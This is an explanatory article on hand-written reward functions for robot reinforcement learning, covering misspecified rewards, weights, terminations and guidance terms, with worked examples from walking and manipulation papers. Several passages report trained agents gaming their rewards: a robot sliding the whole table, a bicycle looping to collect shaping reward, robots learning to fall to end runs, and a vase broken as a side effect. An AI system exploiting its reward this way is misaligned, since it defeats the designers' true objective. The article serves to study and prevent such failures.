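# Hand-written reward functions for robots: what they capture, what they leave out, and the unsafe behaviour that follows

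## What a baseline reward is

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. After every movement, a formula turns what just happened into a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the robot's behaviour to maximise the total. An engineer usually writes the formula by hand. For example, if a robot's job is to move a box across a room, the engineer might give it reward for delivering the box and subtract a little for every second it takes, to discourage dawdling. Suppose a vase of water stands on the straight line between start and finish. The formula doesn't measure the state of the vase, so a well-trained robot goes straight through it, because that earns slightly more reward than going around.

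The vase example is a thought experiment from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). They explain that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest, so a robot trained on it may do a great deal of damage for a tiny gain on the task. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) later built a small playable version in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which a box that can get stuck in a corner replaces the vase. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the harmful route in this version earns only two points more than the careful one, 45 against 43.

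### States, actions and returns

The state, s, is the situation at one moment: the robot's joint angles and speeds, the position of the box and whatever else the world contains. The action, a, is the command that goes to the motors. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to an action. Each step leads from a state s through an action a to a next state s′, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) gives that step its number. The return is the sum over one run:

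G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. For example, with a discount of 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many runs.

A reward function ranks policies, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) that even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as that ranking. Because the reward function adds all its terms into a single sum, a policy can offset a loss under one term with a gain under another.

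Most of the learning happens in a physics simulator, and engineers then transfer the finished policy to the real robot. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a current toolkit that runs thousands of copies of a robot at once on one graphics processor. At every step, the toolkit applies the policy's action, advances the physics, checks whether the run should end, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of separate terms. A humanoid trained this way to follow speed commands ran with a natural gait both in simulation and on hardware. *Isaac Lab* (2025), the larger framework whose design mjlab borrows, also keeps rewards and terminations in separate modules, and its walking policies transferred robustly to two four-legged robots, ANYmal and Spot. But if nobody puts the vase in the simulated room, no reward term can measure what happens to it.

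### The written reward, the true objective and the metric

The baseline reward is the reward function that an expert writes by hand and training starts from, before any feedback corrects it. Its simplest form is a weighted sum, r(s, a) = Σ wᵢ φᵢ(s, a), where each φᵢ measures one feature of the situation and each wᵢ sets how much that feature counts.

A baseline reward has several names in the literature. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) call it a "baseline reward function" in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, call it a prior reward, or an engineer's "best guess". Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call it a proxy, and Leike and colleagues call it the nominal signal. These terms refer to the same thing, though their connotations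 differ slightly. A proxy stands in for something else, while a prior is a first estimate that someone intends to revise.

A baseline reward stands in for the true objective, which is whatever the designer and the people affected want from the robot, whether or not it is written down. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues count passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and regulators among those people. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) assumes that the designer knows the true objective only implicitly and that the robot has no access to it. Leike and colleagues go further and treat even the designer as having no access to it, except through the behaviour the designer hopes to see.

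There is still a precise way to state that a baseline reward falls short. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, write r for the true reward, r̂ for the written one and J for expected return. The written reward is misspecified in an environment if

J_r(π*_r̂) < J_r(π*_r).

A written reward is misspecified in an environment if the policy that is best under it scores lower under the true reward than the best possible policy would. The box-moving reward is fine in an empty room, where avoiding vases can't improve a policy's score, but misspecified in a furnished one, so a reward can pass every test its author runs and still fail in another building.

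The metric is a third thing, the measure people use to judge the finished robot. In mjlab, success rates and tracking errors are in a separate module from the reward. Pan and colleagues trained each policy on a proxy reward, then graded it on a different reward that they treated as the true one. This is possible in a simulation, where researchers decide what counts as true. Nobody has such a function for a robot in somebody's kitchen, and the metric can leave out the same things as the reward. If the success rate counts only delivered boxes, a robot that broke the vase can still get a perfect score. The safe completion rate is the share of runs in which the robot does the task and damages nothing, so it excludes runs with a broken vase, provided that someone checks for the damage.

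### What goes into the formula and around it

Five kinds of ingredient recur:

- A goal term pays for the task, for instance with a bonus when the box reaches its place.
- A penalty term subtracts for something unwanted, such as high motor torque or a collision.
- A guidance term pays for something nobody wants for its own sake, such as the gripper drawing nearer to the box, because it speeds up learning; the literature calls this reward shaping.
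- A termination ends the run early, for example when the robot falls, and so cuts off all later reward.
- A constraint limits some cost, and the policy must respect that limit whatever reward it could gain by breaking it.

*Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the first four for a robot arm. The arm earns a bonus for success and some guidance reward for progress. It loses reward for large actions, abrupt joint movements, collisions and elapsed time, and dropping the object ends the run. In practice, constraints can overlap with terminations, since some designs enforce constraints by ending the run, as *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) does.

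Penalties can easily outnumber the other terms in a reward. The walking reward in *Shape Your Body* (2026) has 23 terms, of which two reward matching the commanded velocity, two reward staying alive and 19 are penalties. A long list of penalties may well protect the robot's own body without protecting the objects around it. For example, one of the 19 penalises self-collision, when parts of the robot strike each other, but that term does not penalise the robot for hitting a vase.

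### Four causes of bad behaviour, and one further problem

A trained robot can break something even when its reward is correct. A broken vase, for example, can have four different causes, and they need different fixes.

The opening example is an omission because the vase matters to the true objective, but no term, termination condition or constraint measures it. A negative side effect is harm that a robot causes, while pursuing its goal, to something the reward does not mention.

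When the weight is wrong, the formula includes the vase but penalises breaking it too little. Cao and colleagues give a toy reward for a car that shows how this can happen: −1 whenever the car is within 0.1 of an obstacle, +10 within 0.5 of the goal, and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discount is 0.99 and two routes end at the goal. One takes 20 steps and grazes an obstacle once, at the tenth step, and the other takes 40 steps and avoids every obstacle. The grazing route returns about 7.3 and the clean one about 6.7, so the trained car grazes the obstacle. A penalty of 2 for the contact would reverse the order.

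A loophole is a way to satisfy a term in the reward without doing what its author meant. If the engineer does add a large penalty for contact between the robot and the vase, the robot can still shove the vase aside with the box and never touch it. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table and learned to slide the whole table. Amodei and colleagues reserve the phrase "reward hacking" for loopholes. Pan and colleagues use it for policies that score highly on the written reward and badly on the true objective, which includes policies that result from omissions and wrong weights.

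The fourth cause is a policy that has not learned to maximise the reward, even though the formula includes a penalty for breaking the vase that is large enough and can't be evaded. The policy may be clumsy, or it may be skilled at the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the second case in a video game. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was already correct, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also distinguish between a flawed specification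 and a correct one from which the system learns the wrong goal.

Only the first three causes are faults of the reward. A rough test for telling them from the fourth is to score the run the designer wanted and the run the robot produced with the written formula. The formula is at fault if the robot's run gets the higher return, while a higher return for the intended run means training failed to find it. This test doesn't settle every case, because a robot can have both problems at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes of misspecified and misgeneralised goals.

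Some old evidence suggests that the three reward faults are not equally harmful. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Four had the right terms but the wrong weights. In the summary of results, the true score dropped in only one of those four, where the reward penalized lane changes too little. (In the Atari game, which the summary counts as harmless, longer training eventually lowered the true score.) The other five measured the wrong quantity, left one out or covered only part of the scene, and the true score dropped in four of them. Nine cases, none involving a legged robot or an arm, are weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that a designer should worry about what the formula measures before worrying about its exact weights.

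Even with a perfect reward, a robot that learns by trial and error can cause damage while it learns. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The reward can correctly assign a severe penalty, but only after the short circuit. Simulation removes much of the danger, since a simulated fall damages nothing, but the danger returns whenever learning continues on hardware. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) gives humanoid robots as an example of machines on which trial runs are expensive or risky. *SLAC* (2025) addresses the problem by having the robot first learn a repertoire of movements in simulation, with penalties for large actions, sudden changes of action, collisions and excessive force. The robot starts to learn tasks in the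 real world only after this stage.

### Two ways to read the formula

How much blame the robot deserves for the vase depends on what one takes the baseline reward to be.

On one reading, a baseline reward is the full specification of the task. This reading draws on the reward hypothesis in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, quoted by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. If the formula is the task, then whatever it leaves out does not matter, and the robot that went through the vase did its job perfectly. Leike and colleagues concede that it can seem unfair to grade an agent on a function it never observes, but reply that real situations are likely to be like this. The hypothesis holds only that some reward function captures what people want, which gives no reason to think that the one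 an engineer wrote does.

The other reading takes the formula as evidence about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues for this reading with the example of an engineer who writes a navigation reward while thinking of lawns and dirt paths. The robot later encounters lava. In the places the engineer had in mind, a reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour as one without, so the missing penalty isn't evidence that the engineer thinks lava is safe. A robot that took this into account would treat the safety of lava as unknown and avoid it or ask for help. The paper proposes a method, also called inverse reward design, that infers a range of possible true rewards from the written one.

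Standard training software implements the first reading, regardless of which one the engineer holds, because it maximises the number it receives. Acting on the second reading requires extra software and an assumption about how good the written reward is as evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the written reward leads to nearly the best behaviour in the environment for which the designer wrote it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill drop that assumption because the hand-written rewards in their test environments lead to very bad behaviour even in the settings they were written for.

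## Writing the terms: goals, penalties and terminations

Standard training software optimizes the reward formula exactly as written, so small choices, such as whether to square an error or where a penalty begins, can change how a robot moves. Walking rewards are good examples because many laboratories publish theirs with every weight. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) gives one for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot of about 50 kg with three motors in each leg. The paper compares two training algorithms and reuses existing rewards for the older one, so the formula is a fair sample of ordinary practice.

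The robot's task is to follow commands over rough ground. Each command sets a forward speed, a sideways speed and a rate of turning. The policy outputs twelve numbers fifty times a second, which set a target angle for each joint. The reward for each step is a weighted sum of nine terms.

| Term | What it computes | Weight | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | exp(−error²/0.25), error in m/s | +1.0 | Going where the command directs |
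| Turn tracking | exp(−error²/0.25), error in rad/s | +0.5 | Turning as commanded |
| Vertical speed | (vertical speed of the body)² | −2.0 | Bouncing |
| Roll and pitch rate | sum of the two rates squared | −0.05 | Rocking |
| Torque | sum of squared joint torques | −0.00001 | Effort |
| Joint acceleration | sum of squared accelerations | −0.00000025 | Jerky joints |
| Change of action | sum of squared changes since the last step | −0.01 | Jerky commands |
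| Air time | time the feet spend off the ground | +0.125 | Stepping, not shuffling |
| Unwanted contact | number of contacts on the wrong body parts | −1.0 | Hitting things with the legs |

The weights are a poor guide to how much each term matters, because the terms come in different units. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the body rises at 0.1 m/s while every joint accelerates at 100 rad/s². The vertical-speed term then subtracts 0.02 from the reward and the acceleration term subtracts 0.03, although the acceleration weight is eight million times smaller.

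### How well each term measures its outcome

The two tracking terms are the goal terms. In training, they measure tracking almost perfectly because the simulator provides the body's exact velocity. The policy also takes that velocity as an input, but on hardware it has to use an estimate, so the real robot can miss the commanded speed even though the term was exact in training.

The terms for vertical speed and rocking are together a proxy for a steady ride, and they measure it well on flat ground. On stairs the body has to rise, so the vertical-speed term penalizes the robot for part of its job. Climbing at 0.2 m/s incurs a penalty of 0.08 per time step. Both terms measure motion rather than tilt, so a robot could lean to one side and stay there without a penalty from either.

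The squared-torque penalty is a proxy for effort. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) show in *Towards bridging the gap* that the heat lost in a motor's windings grows with the square of its torque, by a factor that depends on the motor and its gearing. The penalty therefore tracks heating well, at least when the joints have similar motors. It leaves out mechanical power, which is torque times joint speed, and they note that many walking rewards omit it. They list ANYmal's maximum joint torque as 89 N m. With all twelve joints at that limit, the penalty would be 0.95 per step, nearly as much as the reward for perfect speed tracking.

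Joint acceleration and change of action both stand for smoothness, but the first measures the joint's motion and the second measures the policy's commands. The action term can detect jittery commands even when the simulated joint is too sluggish to follow them. However, its meaning depends on how far an action of 1 shifts the joint's target, which is set outside the formula. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a smaller four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, with a shift of 0.2 radians. The shift is 0.5 radians in Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. Copying an action weight from one set-up to the other changes how much joint movement the penalty tolerates by a factor of 2.5.

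Air time is close to a guidance term and is one of the looser measures. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, used a strong air-time reward on a simulated Unitree B1 and saw the legs swing for too long at low speeds. They think the policy was probably collecting that reward while keeping the four legs' times equal, which another term rewarded.

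The contact term counts touches above a force threshold on parts that should not touch anything. A brush just over the threshold counts the same as a hard blow, whatever the leg has hit.

### Terms that other walking rewards add

The ANYmal formula has no term for tilt, foot clearance, slipping, joint limits or falling. Other recent rewards do, including those Sabatini and colleagues used for the Unitree H1 and G1 humanoids.

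The usual orientation term uses the direction of gravity relative to the robot's body. When the robot stands level, gravity points straight down through the body, so its two horizontal components are zero. At a tilt of θ, their squares add up to sin²θ, which is 0.03 at 10 degrees and 0.25 at 30 degrees. Sabatini and colleagues give this sum a weight of −1.0 on the humanoids. However, level is not always the right posture. In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with an arm on its back to keep working after a motor fails. The body has to lean for the arm to reach low objects, so their term compares the direction of gravity with its direction in a desired posture instead of a level one.

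For foot clearance, Zhong and colleagues penalise the robot by 30 times the squared difference between the desired and actual foot height, while Dowdy and Chagas Vaz reward the Go1 for keeping its feet near a target of 8 cm. Both terms use height as a stand-in for what the designer wants, which is for the foot not to trip, but a foot at 8 cm still catches on a 10 cm step.

Slip terms multiply the foot's horizontal speed by an indicator of whether the foot is on the ground. In the humanoid version by Sabatini and colleagues, a foot counts as grounded if the contact force exceeded 1 newton at any moment in the sensor's recent history. Hu and colleagues infer contact from the height of the foot. Both methods measure sliding well in a simulator, but how much a foot slides there depends on the simulated friction, so designers usually vary the friction during training. In their reward table, Zhong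 and colleagues describe the term for movement of a grounded foot as a penalty but list its weight as +4.0, though the other penalties have minus signs. Taken literally, this would reward the robot for sliding, but presumably the code has the correct sign.

Penalties for joint limits take at least two forms. Sabatini and colleagues penalise the distance, in radians, by which a joint passes a soft limit set short of the mechanical stop. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz apply a penalty of 100 for each joint at its limit. They chose such a large number because earlier policies had been hitting a limit for a single step at a time, which was worthwhile when the penalty was small. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts penalising at 90% of the limit for position and speed and 80% for torque, which leaves a margin for differences between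 the simulated robot and the real one.

Some rewards also penalise hard foot landings. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz penalise the squared force on each foot to soften contact and reduce the risk of hardware damage. The penalty used by He and colleagues applies only when the force on one foot passes 700 newtons, more than ANYmal's whole weight.

Designers usually end the run when the robot falls and subtract a penalty from the reward. He and colleagues end it when the torso hits the ground or tips too far, and subtract 200. Sabatini and colleagues also subtract 200 for the humanoids, but they subtract nothing for ANYmal, which loses only the reward it would have collected in the rest of the run.

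### One time step, worked through

Take two of the ANYmal terms, speed tracking and change of action, with their published weights. The two gaits below are invented.

The first gait is smooth. The command is 1.0 m/s and the robot walks at 0.8 m/s, so the error is 0.2 and the tracking term is exp(−0.04/0.25) = 0.85. The action for each of the twelve joints has changed by 0.3 since the last step. The squares of these changes add up to 12 × 0.09 = 1.08, so with a weight of 0.01 the penalty is about 0.01. The reward for the step is 0.84.

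The other gait vibrates. Its small, rapid steps hold the speed better, at about 0.89 m/s, and the tracking term is 0.95. But every joint changes its action by 1.0 at each time step, so the squared changes add up to 12, the penalty is 0.12, and the reward for the time step is 0.83.

| | Smooth gait | Vibrating gait |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Change of action, weight 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
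| Total | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Total without the action term | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The smooth gait's reward is about 0.01 higher than the vibrating gait's. Without the action term it is 0.10 lower, and a good optimiser would find the vibrating gait. The margin is small enough that the action term's weight affects which gait scores higher. The two gaits tie at a weight of about 0.009. At 0.005, the weight Sabatini and colleagues use on the humanoids, the vibrating gait would score 0.89 and the smooth gait 0.85.

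The other terms in the full reward would also affect the result. A vibrating robot probably has high joint accelerations, which are penalized too. Without the action term, though, the acceleration term would reverse the order only if all twelve joints accelerated at about 180 rad/s². Whether they do depends on how the simulator models the motors. Overlapping smoothness terms therefore give some protection against vibration, but they add more weights to set.

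### Exponential or squared error

Most of these rewards put the speed-tracking error inside an exponential. This keeps the term between 0 and 1, so even very poor tracking can only reduce it to 0. A simpler penalty on the squared error has no such limit. With a weight of 1, it would subtract 4 per step when a robot is 2 m/s too slow, enough to outweigh everything else in the formula.

That choice makes the signal weak far from the target. With the ANYmal formula, a robot standing still under a command of 2 m/s earns about 0.0000001, and speeding up to 0.2 m/s still earns it almost nothing. The difference is too small to detect easily in training. Designers balance this weakness against precision by choosing the width of the curve, and their choices differ a good deal.

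| Formula for speed tracking | Too slow by 0.2 m/s | Too slow by 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: exp(−error²) | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Sabatini and colleagues: exp(−error²/0.25) | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Dowdy and Chagas Vaz: exp(−error) | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Hu and colleagues: exp(−(error/0.3)²) | 0.64 | 0.00001 |

The scores are before weighting, and the error is an absolute value. A wide curve guides an untrained policy but still gives a high score to one that falls 20% short of the target. A narrow curve rewards only accurate tracking, so an untrained policy gets almost no signal to learn from. The version without a square, which Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use, has a sharp peak and keeps rewarding small corrections. Removing the last 0.05 m/s of error raises the score by 0.05, compared with 0.01 under the ANYmal formula. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface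 Operations* changes the curve's width with the error, because its robot starts far from an object and has to finish within centimetres of it.

Penalties are more often plain squares. Squaring keeps the penalty very small for small deviations and makes it large for large ones. It also encourages the robot to spread a movement over its joints. If twelve joints each change their action by 0.1, the squares add up to 0.12. If one joint makes the whole change of 1.2, the square is 1.44, twelve times as much. With absolute values, the penalty would be 1.2 in both cases. Joint-limit terms need a different shape, zero inside the safe range and rising outside it, because a joint's position within the safe range doesn't matter.

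### Sum or product

Multiplying the terms instead of adding them mostly stops the robot from making up for a low score on one with a high score on another. Hu and colleagues give their robot the product of four scores, each between 0 and 1, for speed, turning, tilt and body height. If the robot gets the other three exactly right but leans about nine degrees from the correct posture, their narrow curve for tilt gives it a tilt score of about 0.1. The product is then 0.1 out of 1, whereas a sum would be 3.1 out of 4, and the robot might well keep leaning.

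The same property makes a product hard to learn from. A robot that has just started learning and scores 0.1 on every term gets a reward of 0.0001, and doubling one score to 0.2 raises the reward only to 0.0002. Hu and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty because their robot doesn't learn from the reward directly. It first learns a range of behaviours without a task, then picks the one that suits a given reward.

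Hu and colleagues keep the smoothness and slip penalties as a separate sum and use them throughout the first phase. The penalties suppressed foot-dragging, but they also made the robot explore less and do worse on the tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because the penalties favour standing still. A motionless robot has no joint acceleration, change of action or slip, so it incurs none of the three penalties. Any reward with many movement penalties favours standing still in this way, and the goal term has to be strong enough to outweigh them.

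A reward function can also nest sums and products. Zhong and colleagues score the arm by the exponential of minus the weighted sum of its position and orientation errors. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the arm can't make up for a badly turned gripper by positioning it perfectly. They then add that score to the walking terms, so a gain in one can again make up for a loss in another. When they switch the arm on, they cut the weight on speed tracking from 1.0 to 0.7 and the weight on turning from 0.5 to 0.25, since the robot now has to balance walking against reaching.

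### Penalty or termination

When a termination ends an episode, the robot loses the reward it would have earned by staying upright. The size of that loss depends on the other terms and the discount, because a termination has no weight of its own. Suppose a robot earns 0.84 per step, as in the smooth gait above. With a discount of 0.99, an endless future at that rate is worth 84, and with 0.97 it is worth 28. Sabatini and colleagues use these discounts for the two algorithms they compare, so under the same reward function, a robot that falls loses three times as much with one algorithm as with the other.

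The sign of the reward matters even more. If the penalties outweigh the goal term, so that an average step earns less than zero, ending the run early raises the total reward and the robot can learn to fall over. This is most likely early in training, when the robot can't yet track its target and moves jerkily. A fixed penalty for falling helps, and so does a small reward for every step on which the robot hasn't fallen. The B1 reward by Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, for example, adds 0.75 for each step on which the base, hips and thighs touch nothing.

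The software also has to distinguish a run that ended in failure from one that ran out of time. Simulated runs stop after a fixed time for practical reasons, and a robot that is walking well then has not failed. If the software treats the time limit like a fall, it learns to expect no future reward even when the robot is walking well. Sabatini and colleagues fix this by adding an estimate of the future reward when time runs out, and adding nothing after a real failure. They list mishandled time limits among the main reasons their newer algorithm had lagged behind the older one.

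Terminations and penalties can interfere with each other. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* converts a broken limit into a chance that the run ends, which in effect multiplies the reward for that step by the chance of surviving it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step carries a penalty of 0.4 for using too much power, and that the same surge of power breaks a limit and halves the chance of survival. The penalty shrinks to 0.2 just when it should have its full effect, and if breaking the limit always ends the run, the penalty disappears. The paper avoids this by replacing every such penalty with a positive reward, so that the robot receives up to a fixed amount for using little power. A lower chance of survival then always reduces the reward.

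In an ordinary sum, rewarding calm and penalising agitation have much the same effect as long as runs have a fixed length. The choice matters when runs can end early, because rewards favour longer runs and penalties favour shorter ones.

### Fourteen terms or four

The walking reward by He and colleagues has 14 terms for ANYmal D and 16 for the Fourier GR-1, a humanoid. They sort the terms into three groups:

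- Task terms reward speed and turning, and penalise collisions and falls.
- Regulation terms penalise abrupt actions, joint acceleration and torque, and penalise joints for nearing their limits of position, speed or torque.
- Style terms penalise bouncing, rocking, stamping and slipping, and on the humanoid also having both feet off the ground, holding the body crooked and letting the arms stray.

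A later stage of training adds penalties for moving the joints while the robot is supposed to be standing. Both real robots then crossed stepping stones and beams using the trained policies.

Bjelonic and colleagues use four reward terms on ANYmal and two other four-legged robots. They argue that designers often keep adjusting a reward to make up for faults in the simulator, adding another penalty when the real robot does something the simulated one didn't. So they fix the simulator first. They hang the robot in the air, move its legs for roughly 20 seconds and record the joint angles. They then search over thousands of simulated copies for the values of 49 parameters (inertia, damping, friction and a position offset for each joint, plus one overall delay) that best reproduce the recording.

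The reward that follows has these parts, with weights for ANYmal:

- Speed and turning each earn up to 0.2, through exponentials.
- Energy costs 0.00016 per watt, divided by one plus the square of the commanded speed, because going faster unavoidably takes more power.
- Any collision costs 1.0, where a collision means a thigh touching something or a joint reaching its limit.
- Each foot that lands costs 0.1 times its speed just before touchdown.

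When a robot is commanded to move at 1 m/s, the energy penalty is 0.02 per step if it draws 250 watts (an invented figure), and a foot that lands at 0.5 m/s adds a penalty of 0.05. The penalty for a collision is two and a half times the maximum tracking reward for a step.

The formula has four terms but measures about eight quantities, because the energy term adds up heat in the motors, mechanical power and the work of lifting the body, and the tracking and collision terms each cover two things. The controller also partly replaces a penalty by reducing the torque that pushes a joint further as it nears its stop, both in simulation and on the robot. Still, the formula has no term for change of action, slip, foot clearance or tilt, and it has far fewer weights to set. The energy term seems to replace several of the missing penalties, since jerking and bouncing both waste power.

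The short reward's four terms are enough only when the simulator is accurate, however that accuracy is achieved, as a comparison on the real ANYmal shows. Bjelonic and colleagues trained three policies with the same four terms but different models of the motors. With no motor model, the robot failed to walk forwards and a crane had to catch it. With their fitted parameters, it walked at about 0.85 m/s under a command of 1.0 m/s. It did equally well with an older kind of motor model, a neural network trained on recorded motor data.

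The experiment suggests that some terms in a long reward compensate for flaws in the simulator and have little to do with what the designer wants from the robot. It doesn't show that a long reward is wasteful, because neither study compared the short and long formulas directly, and the tasks differ. Bjelonic and colleagues' policies walk without a map of the ground, mostly on flat surfaces and stairs, while He and colleagues' policies place their feet on narrow beams.

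### Rewards for hands and arms

Manipulation rewards use the same ingredients, but their goal terms measure an object instead of the robot's body.

A common test is to have a robot hand turn a cube in its fingers. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) uses three reward terms for this task: the cube's rotation speed about the vertical axis, a penalty of 100 if the cube falls, and a penalty equal to the squared change of action. The paper multiplies each term by the step length of 0.05 seconds, so a drop subtracts 5, which is the reward for five seconds of turning at 1 rad/s. A drop also ends the run, so the hand loses any reward it would have received afterwards. The action penalty has an unusually clear physical meaning. Cables drive the fingers, and a change of action is proportional to the length of cable that a motor has to pull in within one step, so the penalty keeps the commands within what the motors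 can do.

*WM-Craftnet* (2026) uses twelve terms for a similar task. They reward rotation up to a maximum speed and also cover the object's drift and wobble, torque, mechanical work, large actions, the fingertips' contact with the object and the posture of the hand. Runs end if the object drops, tips too far from the intended axis, or goes too long without turning. The last rule prevents the safe but useless strategy of gripping the object tightly and never moving it.

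*Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) explains the reason for each term. Its reward function rewards only rotation in the desired direction and penalises rotation about other axes. A penalty on the object's linear speed discourages the hand from pushing the object instead of rolling it. Another penalty keeps the fingers near a grasp known to hold the object, and penalties on torque and work limit effort.

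Rewards for picking things up usually follow the stages of the task. For grasping, *DexRepNet++* (2026) rewards bringing the fingertips close to the object (a guidance term), lifting it off the table and delivering it to the target. It also penalises penetration, where the simulated hand overlaps the object or the table. Real objects can't overlap, so this penalty guards against a flaw of simulation, though pressing too hard causes the overlap.

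*Geometry-aware RL for Manipulation of Varying Shapes and Deformable Objects* (2025) changes the reward weights over time. In one of its tasks, a run lasts 100 steps, and the reward at each step subtracts 0.8 times the object's distance from its goal and 0.4 times its rotation error. At the very end, those weights rise to 4.0 and 2.0. The penalties on the object's speed and on changes of action stay the same, so a robot may take an awkward path as long as the object ends up in the right place.

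### What these terms measure well

Nearly all these formulas use velocity, tilt, joint angles, torque and contact. A simulator already computes most of these quantities to advance the physics, so a designer gets exact values without extra work. This is a large part of why hand-written rewards capture the task, balance and the robot's own effort as well as they do.

Hardware results support this. The Go1 that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained with 19 reward terms followed changing speed commands about as well as the manufacturer's controller, and it stayed upright through three increasingly hard kicks. Both the reward and the random pushes applied to the simulated robot every 10 to 15 seconds during training helped it withstand the kicks. Bjelonic and colleagues had ANYmal D walk 4.1 km around a running track on one battery charge. It used 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than an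 earlier ANYmal, although the robot's version and the weather also differed.

Smoothness is also easy to measure, joint by joint, but is only part of what people mean by moving well. Sabatini and colleagues trained the G1 humanoid with penalties on abrupt actions, joint acceleration, and deviations of the hips, arms, fingers and torso. They found that the robot did not always move naturally even when its reward was high, and they suggest the reward may need to be re-examined.

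## Guidance terms and tuning by trial and error

The walking rewards above score a robot at every time step on how well it keeps to its commanded speed, so even a poor policy usually gets some signal about whether it is improving. Many tasks have no such measure. In brick stacking, for example, a brick is either on top of another or it isn't, and a robot that moves at random will almost never put it there. Designers therefore add guidance terms, which reward progress towards success.

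### When success is too rare to learn from

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second one. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the arm could learn to lift a brick or to stack one it already held, but it never learned the whole task, because random movement practically never produces a grasp followed by a stack. They then added guidance in stages.

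| What the reward pays for | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| 1.0 for stacked bricks | Nothing |
| The same, plus 0.25 for lifting the brick | To grasp, very slowly |
| The same, plus 0.125 for reaching the brick | To grasp much sooner, but nothing further |
| The same, plus terms that grow as the gripper nears the first brick and the held brick nears the second | The whole task |

*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) found much the same with a simulated hand. A reward for success alone failed on most of its tasks and worked only on the one in which the hand turns an object it already holds.

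Sparse feedback can work. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, describes a simulated bicycle that learned to balance from only a penalty for falling over. It took about 500 falls on average, and Randløv attributes this slowness partly to the sparse feedback. But Randløv also sees an advantage: the trainer only has to say which outcomes are good or bad, so the learner can find solutions that nobody knew. A guidance term reduces the learner's freedom to do this because it contains the designer's own idea of how to do the task. Knox and colleagues summarize the standard textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

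### How guidance can make circling the best policy

A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example of what can go wrong. A bicycle moves along a row of four places, with the goal beyond the last one. Each step between places gives a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. Riding straight from the first place to the goal gives a total reward of 97.

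To speed up learning, the designer adds a reward of 3 for every step towards the goal but no extra penalty for steps away from it. The direct ride now returns 106. But a step forward gives a net reward of 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, 107 of these loops return more than the direct ride, and the bicycle can make any number of them.

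Discounting can hide the fault. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct ride is worth about 103 and endless looping about 51, so the best policy still goes to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.999, the direct ride is worth about 106 and looping about 501, so the best policy never reaches the goal. A designer could therefore make looping the best policy by changing the discount factor for unrelated reasons.

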